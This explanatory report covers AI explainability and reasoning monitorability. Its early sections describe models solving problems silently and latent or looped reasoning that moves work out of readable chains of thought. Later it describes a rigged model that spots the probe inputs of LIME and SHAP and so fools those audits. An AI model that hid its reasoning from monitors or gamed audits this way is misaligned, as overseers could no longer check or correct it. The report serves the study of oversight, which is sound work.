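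Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has found the same trend across developers. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One of the institute's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any steps. It rates difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only those that would take about 6 minutes.

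Model size may be part of the reason, since OpenAI had pointed out in 2025 that larger models have more opportunity to reason internally.

A model that can solve a problem silently can still write out its steps, so requiring them need not make its answers worse. But because the model doesn't need the steps, they may be a justification added afterwards. Only a model that can't solve the problem without writing has to put at least some of the real work in the text. Earlier models couldn't silently solve a problem that would have taken the student 20 minutes, but Astra easily could.

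The OpenAI team's remedy in 2025 was to use a smaller model and let it write more. If silent reasoning keeps improving as models grow, that remedy means giving up some of the capability of larger models, and probably more with each generation. This is an inference, not a measurement. Training methods like Anwar and Bakker's could slow the increase, and even Astra presumably still needs written steps for problems much harder than the 40-minute ones.

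In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI described keeping reasoning monitorable as a core goal of its research.

### Latent reasoning

In latent reasoning, a model's intermediate steps stay as numbers instead of being turned into words. This can let each step carry more information. A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most about 17 bits per token. Its internal state at that moment might be a list of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits. Much of that is probably redundant, but writing a token discards nearly all of it, whereas a latent step can keep it.

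Some designs replace the written steps altogether. Others, called looped models, keep them but run the text through the same layers several times before writing each token, so more of the computation is not written down. Davies and Bearman report that latent reasoning has proved feasible in research models and that replacing language "could yield significant efficiency and capability gains", but that no leading model has been confirmed to use a fully latent design. Journalists reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, but OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this.

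Requiring models to reason in readable text would exclude fully latent designs and any capability they could add. That may be the largest loss from keeping reasoning readable, but for now it is mostly a forecast. Looped models are a harder case for such a requirement because they still produce text.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests looped models by changing the number of loops in two Ouro models and measuring monitorability on eight tasks. On most tasks, the models wrote about as much with eight loops as with four. Changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in reasoning length or success rate. A regulator who checked only that a model still wrote long reasoning could therefore miss a shift of work into the loops.

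### Requiring developers to disclose monitorability

Davies and Bearman propose that developers of the most advanced models regularly report how monitorable their models are. From 21 candidates, they chose five indicators:

- **Access:** whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the basic design of the model, including whether it has other ways to reason.
- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.
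- **Faithfulness:** how well the reasoning matches the computation, according to several tests, because no single test detects every kind of mismatch.
- **Detection:** the share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions.

This is much less than full explainability. Regulators would learn how far they can rely on a model's reasoning, but nobody would have to explain the model, and developers could still build whatever they liked. Rudin similarly suggests that organisations using opaque models should have to report how accurate interpretable ones are. In both cases the direct burden is testing and reporting, and the developer gives up no capability unless someone acts on the results.

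Developers already do much of the testing. Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026, and found that each of the five indicators had been reported by at least one developer, but that no developer had reported all five. The developers use different tests, so their results are hard to compare. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's researchers released most of their test data and the code for calculating the score, which should make common measurements easier.

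Access is the most contentious of the five. Competitors could use raw reasoning to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of the reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models omitted it by default. A bank using such a model might have no raw reasoning to examine or show to an applicant. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with the evaluation organisation METR under agreed terms.

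Disclosure might also make developers more willing to accept the monitorability tax. A company that accepts it alone risks falling behind, and published figures would let each company see whether its competitors were accepting it too. But disclosure may put only weak pressure on developers. OpenAI disclosed the drop in Astra's monitorability, drew considerable criticism for it and released the model anyway.

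## Whether explainable systems are more brittle or more shallow

A developer who gives up some accuracy to make a system explainable might regain it later if the explainable system handles unfamiliar inputs better. Critics of full explainability expect instead that a system simple enough to explain will be brittle as well as shallow.

A short list of rules can be brittle. The CORELS model predicts an arrest for a man of 20 with no prior offences, but not for the same man at 21. Anyone who reads the list can see where its predictions change abruptly, whereas a neural network may have similar jumps where nobody has looked.

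### Predicting outside the training data

Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, compared readable and opaque models on nine scientific datasets, on subjects ranging from the melting points of compounds to the weight of fish. The opaque models were random forests and neural networks that used every column. The readable model was a straight line fitted to a single quantity. To find that quantity, a program multiplied together a few randomly chosen columns, each raised to some power or replaced by its logarithm. It did this 500,000 times and kept the product that best tracked the target. For the strength of concrete, one result was

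cement^(1/2) × age^(1/4) / (fine aggregate^(1/2) × water^(3/2))

An engineer can see from this that concrete gets stronger with more cement and more time to set, and weaker with more water.

The team tested the models on familiar and unfamiliar cases. The familiar cases were rows held back at random, which resemble the training data. For the unfamiliar cases, the team grouped similar rows into clusters and held back whole clusters. The table shows the median error relative to the spread of the true values, so 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average.

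| Model | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Readable formula | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Opaque models | 0.33 | 0.77 |

On unfamiliar cases, the opaque models lost nearly all of their lead over the formulas but stayed slightly ahead on average, and neither kind of model did well. The formulas won about 40% of the comparisons on these cases, up from 13% on familiar ones.

The design probably favoured the formulas. To choose each formula, Muckley and colleagues relied partly on extra clusters that they never gave the opaque models. They also left the opaque models on their default settings, arguing that tuning often improves results on familiar data but worsens them on unfamiliar data.

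*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger readable model, a GAM with a curve for each fact and a surface for each pair of facts. The researchers cut a region out of the middle of each dataset, trained the model on everything outside it and tested it inside. A lender would face the same problem if it had to assess a middle-aged borrower with an average income but had no records of similar borrowers. A search program adjusted each region until a simple model made poor predictions there.

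They compared the additive model with LightGBM, a leading program for building boosted trees. Both were less accurate inside the gap, but the additive model lost less accuracy on 18 of the 22 datasets. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. On average, the additive model's R² fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's, though two datasets account for much of this difference and the median was about 0.12.

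The additive model's smoothness, rather than its readability, may explain its better results. Its curves continue smoothly across a gap, while a tree gives the same answer to every case that reaches the same branch. An opaque model that also varied smoothly might have done equally well. The additive model could fail badly too, since the team excluded 13 datasets on which neither model beat the average inside the gap.

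With a readable model, people can at least see where its predictions rest on little data. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot the training data along with each curve, so a lender could see that the curve for very high incomes is based on a handful of borrowers. Checking every plot would take patience, because a model with 20 inputs has 20 curves and 190 surfaces, one for each pair of inputs.

### Concept-based models on damaged images

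Models that predict from a list of concepts have a further weakness, because damage to the input can distort the explanation as well as the answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on photographs with simulated faults, including noise, fog and dead pixels. All three process the photograph with the same opaque network, CLIP, and then score the concepts. For comparison, the researchers also tested a simple classifier attached directly to CLIP, with no concepts in between. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on clean and moderately damaged images, for everyday objects (ImageNet) and bird species.

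| Model | Objects, clean | Objects, damaged | Birds, clean | Birds, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |
| LF-CBM | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| PCBM | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| No concepts | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |

All four models lost between 22 and 25 points on everyday objects, so the concepts made little difference to brittleness there. On birds, the concept models lost 27 to 41 points, while the model without concepts lost 22.

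The explanations degraded more than CLIP's internal description of the image. Under the heaviest damage, the highest-ranked concept changed in at least 82% of images on average for every model tested. In one example, noise made a model mistake a sulphur-crested cockatoo for an American egret. The model still listed concepts to support its answer, so a user had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Having separate concepts made a partial repair possible. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's score changed when they damaged the images, then removed the least stable concepts and retrained the final step. Accuracy on damaged images rose by about 1 point for objects and by 2 to 10 points for birds, but fell slightly on clean images. The researchers needed to be able to remove concepts one at a time, but they didn't need to understand them.

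*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tested a network that predicts the emotions in film music from seven features that musicians had rated, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity. The researchers made tiny changes to the audio, calculated to disrupt the predictions as much as possible. The interpretable model withstood these changes substantially better than two opaque ones, one of which had the same structure and lacked only the training on named features. However, the interpretable model also learned from 5,000 rated clips, whereas the opaque ones had only 360, so the extra data may explain part of its advantage.

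Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that such results conflict because researchers test different kinds of change. They used an image generator that let them alter either a picture's underlying code or individual concepts in it. Under deliberate attack, a concept model resisted changes to the code better than an ordinary classifier, but was more vulnerable to changes in the concepts. When the researchers reversed many concepts at once, a model with 27 concepts was slightly more stable than the ordinary classifier, and one with 36 was slightly less stable. Using concepts seems to change which inputs a model fails on without reliably making it more or less brittle overall.

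### Predicting a failure from a circuit

Even if readable models break as often as opaque ones, people may find the failures sooner. Gao and colleagues did this with one of OpenAI's sparse models, in which training sets most weights to zero. Python programmers write a list between square brackets, and they can put one list inside another. The model had to choose whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two, and it did so in three steps:

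1. One channel responds to every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages that response over all the text so far, as a measure of how deeply the lists are nested.
3. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold. Above it, the model predicts two closing brackets, and below it, one.

The second step is weak because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes it with two brackets. If the same list runs to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes it with only one.

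The researchers correctly predicted that long lists would fool the model and that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would make a simple list look nested. The errors on long lists occurred in the full model as well as in the extracted circuit, and they closely followed the strength of the averaged signal.

Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar capability, so the weakness was not specific to sparse training. The dense models may well compute a similar average, although failing on the same inputs doesn't prove that they do.

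A tester with no explanation could also have tried longer lists, which is fairly obvious, but the trick with stray brackets is harder to think of without knowing about the average. An engineer who knows about the average can also see that the model needs a count that doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. But the team picked this circuit partly because it looked simple, so it's uncertain how often the same approach would work on complicated behaviour.

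Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that all explanations of models should be precise enough to be proved wrong, give the same result when the analysis is repeated, and predict failures that nobody has yet seen. They say many current explanations do not meet this standard.

### Brittleness in opaque models

The most capable opaque models also fail on small changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in sets of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When passing a set required answering all four variants correctly four times each, the same five models passed an average of 86% of sets.

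Some of this drop would occur even if errors were scattered at random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. When one of the better models failed a set, it usually failed on one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. In one set of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and gave 11 wrong answers across the other three variants combined.

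This is brittleness in the ordinary sense, because a minor change to an easy question turns reliable success into failure. But it doesn't show that people would do better. Human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, and the researchers did not test whether they would be right every time. The researchers also selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

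Models were often more reliable when they reasoned for longer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 63% of sets at low effort and 80.5% at high effort, with large gains on maths and hardly any on vision. People can partly read this reasoning, so the more readable process was not more brittle here, though the gain presumably came from the extra computation rather than the readability.

Opaque models are also vulnerable to changes that people can't see. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made an image network mistake a panda for a gibbon by adding faint noise. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) links such errors to the way networks pack overlapping concepts into the same units. If so, training a network to keep its concepts apart might make it harder to fool. But when the researchers varied how tightly a set of image models had to compress information,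 all the models remained about equally easy to attack.

### The pneumonia model

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a flaw that ordinary accuracy tests would have missed. They had trained a readable additive model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one of its 56 components lowered the predicted risk for people with asthma. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the team checked the data. Patients with asthma had probably done better because doctors treated their lung problems quickly and aggressively.

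The pattern was real, so it made the model more accurate on past patients. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma might lose the treatment that had kept them alive. An opaque model trained on the same records could easily have learned the same pattern, and the problem would not have shown up in its test scores.

Because the model was additive, a doctor could set the asthma component to zero without changing the others. The team could also add a column showing whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist, which would help the model separate the effect of asthma from that of treatment.

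Readability helped here because someone recognised the pattern as wrong. Readers could easily miss a wrong pattern that sounds reasonable. For example, the model's curve for age rises suddenly at 86 and falls after 100. This might reflect how hard doctors try to save patients of different ages, but a reader can't tell from the curve whether it does.

### Shallow systems and shallow explanations

Critics who call explainable systems shallow can mean either that the system leaves out part of the task, as the expert systems of the 1980s did, or that the explanation leaves out part of the system. In the second case, the system may be doing something much more complicated than the explanation describes.

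Requiring readable models can produce shallow systems. In the corrupted-image tests, the concept models scored lower on clean photographs than the classifier without concepts, by 4 to 10 points on everyday objects and 4 to 6 points on birds. CLIP's output therefore seems to contain useful information that the lists of concepts leave out, although differences in training may account for some of the gap. The scientific formulas had twice the error of opaque models on familiar data. But much of the extra detail the opaque models had learned was of little use on unfamiliar clusters, so their scores may overstate the depth of what they had learned.

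Opaque systems can be shallow too. Lee and colleagues describe language models that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Some answered correctly even when they saw only one sentence, which means they were relying on clues in the wording. If contradictions in the training data often contain the word "not", for example, a model can score well by looking for it. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found in 2026 that in about 8% of wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, overlooking a detail the researchers had changed.

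Explaining an opaque model's decisions afterwards doesn't make the system shallower, but the explanation may be shallow or wrong. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) cites work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who showed how to manipulate two popular feature-importance methods, LIME and SHAP. A dishonest lender could build a model that scores real applicants by postcode, but detects the artificially altered files these methods rely on and scores those by income alone. The explanation would then show income as the most important factor.

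Explanations can also go wrong even when the developer is honest. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues cite two studies in which small, deliberate changes to an input altered the concepts that a method reported, while the model's output stayed the same. Lee and colleagues describe a feature, found in chat conversations, that seemed to control a language model's refusals but didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

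Two explanations can also fit the same data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that must assign a grammatical gender to "doctor" in Spanish. One of its units is active whenever the model uses the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the unit might stand for "doctor", which would suggest bias, or for "male", which would not. Only sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs can show which explanation is right.

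Laws that require reasons for a system's decisions are more likely to produce shallow explanations than shallow systems, because a developer can keep the opaque model and add an explanation method. Requiring full explainability would in principle prevent this, but it would probably make systems that handle images and language shallower.

That assumes somebody checks the explanations. If a regulator only reads them, even a rule requiring full explainability could leave opaque models in use with convincing but false explanations. A regulator could catch some of these models by editing real applicants' files and checking the explanations against the new decisions. Slack's trick would be harder to hide from this test, because the edited files would closely resemble genuine ones.

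## How people behave when decision rules are disclosed

Loan applicants who get an accurate explanation of a lender's model can use it to raise their scores, whether or not they become more likely to repay. Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for decisions about people who respond this way.

### A lender that counts phone calls

Suppose a lender notices that people who make more phone calls tend to repay their loans, and announces that every call in the coming week will add 2 points to an applicant's score. Extra calls take time and money, and each one is more trouble than the last. In a simple model from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, each applicant makes the number of extra calls that maximises

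(points per call × extra calls) − ½ × c × (extra calls)²

where c measures how hard that person finds it to make extra calls. The best number of extra calls is the points per call divided by c.

Ana normally makes 30 calls a week and Ben makes 20, so without the announcement they would have scored 60 and 40. Ana is busy and has a c of 0.2, while Ben has more free time and a c of 0.1. After the announcement Ana makes 10 extra calls and Ben makes 20, so both reach 40 calls and 80 points, and the lender can no longer tell them apart.

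If they had been equally good at gaming, the lender would have lost nothing. If both had made 20 extra calls, they would have ended with 50 and 40, and the lender could have subtracted 40 points from everyone. Gaming makes predictions worse mainly because some people find it easier than others.

The lender can limit the damage by offering fewer points. At 1 point per call, Ana makes 5 extra calls and Ben makes 10, which leaves them at 35 and 30, so Ana is ahead again. Björkegren and colleagues build this adjustment into training:

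standard rule: minimise the average of (y − α − βx)²

strategy-robust rule: minimise the average of (y − α − β(x + β/c))²

Here y is the score the applicant deserves, x is their normal number of calls, β is the number of points per call and α is a constant. The second formula replaces the normal number of calls with the number the applicant will make once they know the rule. The resulting rule fits past data slightly worse, but it should perform better in use if the lender's estimates of c are roughly right.

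### Gaming and real improvement

Ben's extra calls are gaming because they raise his score without making him any more likely to repay. If the lender instead gave points for clearing old debts, some applicants would clear them and might become safer borrowers. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018, revised 2023), gives the example of an exam that leads students to study and so learn something useful.

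A lender could encourage this by scoring people only on factors that cause repayment, much as Vredenburgh recommends. But it would then have to ignore signals that only correlate with repayment, such as phone calls, and its predictions might get worse.

### Secrecy and retraining

Companies more often keep their rules secret and retrain them when behaviour changes, but secrecy doesn't always work. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a con artist who spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in one day.

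Retraining can fail too. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule that scores 10,000 people on three behaviours. The first behaviour best predicted the right decision but was also the easiest to change. Half the people could change their behaviour ten times as easily as the other half. The table shows the average squared error on the training data and after people had responded to the rule.

| Rule | On training data | In use |
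|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Strategy-robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

After people gamed the first behaviour, the retrained rule gave it almost no weight. People then stopped gaming it and changed the other two instead, so the next round of training restored the original rule. The rules were still swinging back and forth after 1,000 rounds. The simulation uses numbers chosen to make gaming especially harmful, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually does. Anyone who looked only at the training data would also have picked the wrong rule, because the strategy-robust rule looks worst on that data.

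### The Kenyan phone experiment

To find out how real people respond, Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. They modelled it on digital credit, in which an app analyses how people use their phones to decide whether to lend to them. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them.

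They recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones, and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Each week the app offered a "challenge", and the researchers sent the earnings by mobile money. A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent. There were three kinds of week:

- In control weeks, participants got a flat payment however they used their phones.
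- In simple weeks, the app paid for one behaviour that the researchers had picked at random, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call.
- In complex weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were a particular type of person, such as a high earner. Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like someone who was intelligent, married or good with technology.

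The control weeks showed how people normally behaved, and the simple weeks showed how much they changed each behaviour when paid for it. The researchers used this data to build a standard rule and a strategy-robust rule for each type of person, then tested the rules in the complex weeks.

In the complex weeks, the rule and whether the participant could see it were both chosen at random. Some participants learned only the target and the maximum reward. Others also saw the whole formula in words, such as a base payment of 200 shillings, plus 5 for every 10 calls made and minus 1 for every 10 texts sent. They could move sliders on the screen to see what different behaviour would earn.

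Each rule used at most three behaviours, partly so that it would fit on a small phone screen. The disclosed rules were therefore fully explainable. The experiment was designed so that any response to them was gaming, since making more calls for a week does not make someone a high earner.

### What each behaviour costs to change

The researchers used the simple weeks to estimate c for each behaviour. One cent divided by c is the number of extra actions a typical participant would take in a week if the app paid one cent per action.

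| Behaviour | c | Extra actions at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Number of different people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Participants changed the number of texts easily because texts are cheap, and found it easier to make calls than to get others to call them. Simple counts were easier to change than complex measures, such as how much someone's texting varies from day to day. This is a problem for explainability because a rule that people can understand at a glance tends to use simple counts.

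People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour to game the app. It was about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th. Participants who said they had advanced technical skills found it only 9% easier than the rest, so a lender couldn't identify most of the people who were good at gaming the app by asking about such skills.

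A lender that can't run an experiment could ask people to guess the costs. Björkegren and colleagues tried this with 171 people, mostly online workers plus a few experts, and the guesses correlated at 0.30 with the measured costs. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), one respondent planned to call a friend and leave the line open all day.

### What disclosure did to behaviour and accuracy

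The standard rule for spotting high earners added 0.625 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The strategy-robust rule gave calls nearly the same weight, but reduced the penalty for texts sent by about three quarters and gave no weight to texts received. It added a small penalty for texts sent or received in the evening, which are harder to change.

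Participants who could see the formula for the income challenge made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts than in control weeks, both of which the formula rewarded. Those who knew only the target made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, which lost them money. All four estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance, but the pattern was similar across the challenges. When the formula was disclosed, 75% of the estimated changes were in the direction that paid, compared with 39% when people had to guess it.

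The researchers measured accuracy by payment error, the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid given their actual income, intelligence or other characteristic. The table shows the average error in dollars across all challenges.

| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23% (95% range roughly 11% to 35%). Disclosing the strategy-robust version instead would result in 9.3% more error than keeping the standard rule secret (95% range roughly 1% to 18%). The strategy-robust rule's error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when secret.

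The two losses were 17% and 6% in the 2023 version of the paper. Its main comparison averaged only the income and intelligence challenges, while the 2025 version covers all the challenges, which may explain much of the difference.

Full disclosure therefore made the rules less accurate, although the researchers hadn't simplified them any further. This loss is different from the one Rudin and her critics argue about, which comes from choosing a readable model. A lender with an excellent readable model could still lose accuracy by publishing it. If the lender knew how easily people could change each behaviour, it could avoid much of that loss, since the strategy-robust rules removed an estimated 59% of it.

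The 23% may be higher than most institutions would see, because Björkegren and colleagues favoured types of person for which the two rules differed most. They note in the appendix that this tends to pick out cases sensitive to gaming. For income alone, disclosing the standard rule raised the error by only about 4%, well within the margin of error. On the other hand, participants had less than a week to respond to each rule and could earn at most about $10. People who wanted a large loan and had months to prepare might game a rule more.

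The rules were also poor predictors to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income, so an app that ignored it and paid everyone the same would have had an error only about 1% higher. Once disclosed, the standard rule for income may have been no better than paying everyone the same. A lender whose data predict repayment well could lose more accuracy through disclosure, but might rely on facts that are harder to fake than texts.

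### When people know only that AI is judging them

Participants in Kenya who saw only the target were in much the same position as many job applicants, who know that an AI system will assess them but not what it looks for. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies of such people, with 13,342 participants in total. They found that people who expect AI to assess them present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expect a human to, and called this the AI assessment effect.

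The table shows four of the studies in which people described themselves. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Situation | Participants | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for a real job | 278 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 0.30 |
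| Imagined application, first of two stages | 1,138 | 0.26 |

Freelancers on Upwork applied for one of two identical event-planning jobs. One advertisement said AI would assess applications, and the other said a human would. The researchers couldn't assign freelancers completely at random, so the controlled studies are better evidence of cause.

In the college study, participants rated how analytically they would approach a task at 6.00 out of 7 under AI assessment and 5.59 under human assessment. Their ratings for an intuitive approach were 4.20 under AI assessment and 4.82 under human assessment. The researchers deliberately told them nothing about the task. Participants also thought AI would value analytical qualities much more than a human would, and those who believed this more strongly tended to describe themselves as more analytical.

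In the representative sample, neither people's knowledge of AI nor their attitude towards it significantly changed the effect, but age did. The effect was stronger among younger people and was no longer clear above about age 62.

People have nothing to gain or lose from how they describe themselves in a survey, so Goergen and colleagues also used a task with a real reward. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and told them truthfully that the ranking would help decide who got into an exclusive pool of research participants. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 16 under AI assessment and 18 under human assessment, a small but clear shift towards analytical attributes when AI did the assessing.

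Having a human make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a later study with the same ranking task, the median was 18 when AI alone would judge, 20 when a human would, and 19 when AI would handle the first stages and a human would decide at the end.

### Who would get the job

Study 3 tested whether the effect could change who gets selected. Participants described twice, at least four days apart, how they approached tasks. Many expected to be assessed by AI on one occasion and by a human on the other. Some first described themselves with no assessment, as a rough guide to what they were normally like.

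On the first occasion, the average analytical score was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor. People made themselves sound more analytical for both kinds of assessor, but the increase was more than twice as large for AI. When the same people faced both, they averaged 6.00 for AI and 5.52 for a human.

The researchers then imagined an employer that accepted anyone who scored above 6. With that threshold, 27% of participants would have got the job only if AI assessed them. They reported a similar pattern for other thresholds.

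The 27% probably includes some people whose scores would have changed anyway. Someone who averages about 6 might score 5.8 one week and 6.2 the next, whoever assessed them. A better estimate of how many people benefited from AI assessment would subtract those who passed only when a human assessed them. The employer was also hypothetical, and a real one would normally look at more than one questionnaire.

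### Changing what people think the AI wants

These participants were all told that an AI would assess them, but not how it would judge them, so they guessed. The AI assessment effect is therefore not evidence that explainability changes behaviour, and it might even be a reason to explain more. If applicants knew that an employer's system valued creativity, they would have less reason to present themselves as analytical.

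Goergen and colleagues advise organisations to check for the effect in their own assessments and address it. They note that laws requiring more information about how an AI system decides could change how people respond. They suggest remedies ranging from correcting people's beliefs to amending the law.

Two of their experiments come close to testing fuller disclosure. Both used the ranking task and added a third group, who also expected an algorithm to judge them but first had to question their assumptions about it. In one, this group wrote reasons they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at. In the other, the researchers told the group it was a mistake to think that algorithms can't handle emotions and intuition, and asked them to give a reason it was a mistake. The table shows the median rank totals, where a lower number means a more analytical self-description.

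| Experiment | Human | Algorithm | Algorithm, after questioning assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the opposite | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Consider emotions and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |

The first exercise removed the effect, and the second reversed it. People who had just argued that the algorithm might reward intuition presented themselves as more intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. This suggests they were still trying to do well in the assessment and had only changed their minds about which traits would help.

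Participants were not told the real criteria in either experiment, so neither shows what full disclosure would do. The Kenyan results suggest that people would tailor their behaviour to the disclosed criteria instead of to a shared guess. If an employer published its criteria, applicants might stop exaggerating how analytical they are and start exaggerating whatever the criteria rewarded. Goergen and colleagues also cite work by Suen and Hung on job interviews, in which different AI interfaces, some more transparent than others, could increase or decrease faking.

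### Conformity and predictability

Emanuel de Bellis, one of the researchers, has said that people become "analytical, rule-compliant, predictable". The studies measured analytical behaviour directly. They also found that people try to meet what they think is the assessor's standard, which is a kind of compliance, although nobody had given them a rule to follow.

The studies did not measure whether people became more predictable. Their main results compare averages, which can rise without anyone becoming easier to predict. If every applicant's score rose by 0.4, for example, it would be just as hard as before to guess which of two applicants scored higher. To test predictability, researchers could ask observers to forecast what particular people will do, and compare their accuracy with and without AI assessment. The studies also covered only how people presented themselves during an assessment,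 not how they behaved once they had the job.

Adapting to an assessor makes people's real characteristics harder to predict. If all applicants call themselves analytical, an employer can easily forecast what the next one will say but learns less about what that person is like. The same thing happened in Kenya, where the disclosed rules were worse at identifying these characteristics.

But the Kenyan researchers could predict how much gaming would affect some of their rules. Their model forecast an average error of $4.02 for the disclosed strategy-robust rules, close to the actual $4.13. It did badly on the standard rules, forecasting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. An institution that has measured how people respond may therefore be able to predict a rule's overall effect even when it can't tell which people are gaming it.

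The evidence for control is stronger. The designers of the Kenyan app chose which behaviours to reward. People who could see the rule mostly changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction, while those who knew only the target often changed it in the opposite direction. Disclosure made the incentive work, as Pamuk feared it would in child protection. But the payments were small, the participants had volunteered, and changing how many texts they sent for a week took little effort. The experiment doesn't show how far people would go to satisfy a rule that required something they cared about.

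### Telling regulators instead of the public

One way to keep AI systems accountable without encouraging gaming is to disclose their details only to people with no reason to game them. Eli Talbert, a data scientist at the US Department of Defense writing in a personal capacity, argues for this in *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Talbert distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and results, from "operational transparency", which shows the decision criteria to the people being assessed.

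Talbert considers operational transparency risky when three conditions hold together:

- People have strong incentives to get a better result from the system.
- They have the technical ability to work out how their data affect the decision.
- There is a gap between what the system measures and the outcome it is meant to achieve.

Talbert thinks credit scores and search engines meet all three conditions. One industry exists to raise people's credit scores without making them better borrowers, and another to move web pages up the search results without making them more informative. In such cases, Talbert would disclose the details only to regulators, independent auditors and qualified researchers. Researchers could study them in secure facilities, much as they already work with confidential US Census Bureau data.

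The people affected would still learn that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and would have some way to challenge the result. Talbert accepts that disclosing so little makes a challenge harder. A refused applicant who knows only that the lender considered "phone use" can't tell whether it counted their calls correctly. A counterfactual explanation would be more useful to an honest applicant, but also to one who wanted to game the score.

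The proposal also depends on regulators doing their job. Talbert would strengthen weak enforcement by letting auditors inspect private models and requiring companies to report large differences in how their systems treat different groups. That may take years, and in the meantime keeping the rule secret would protect careless lenders as well as careful ones.

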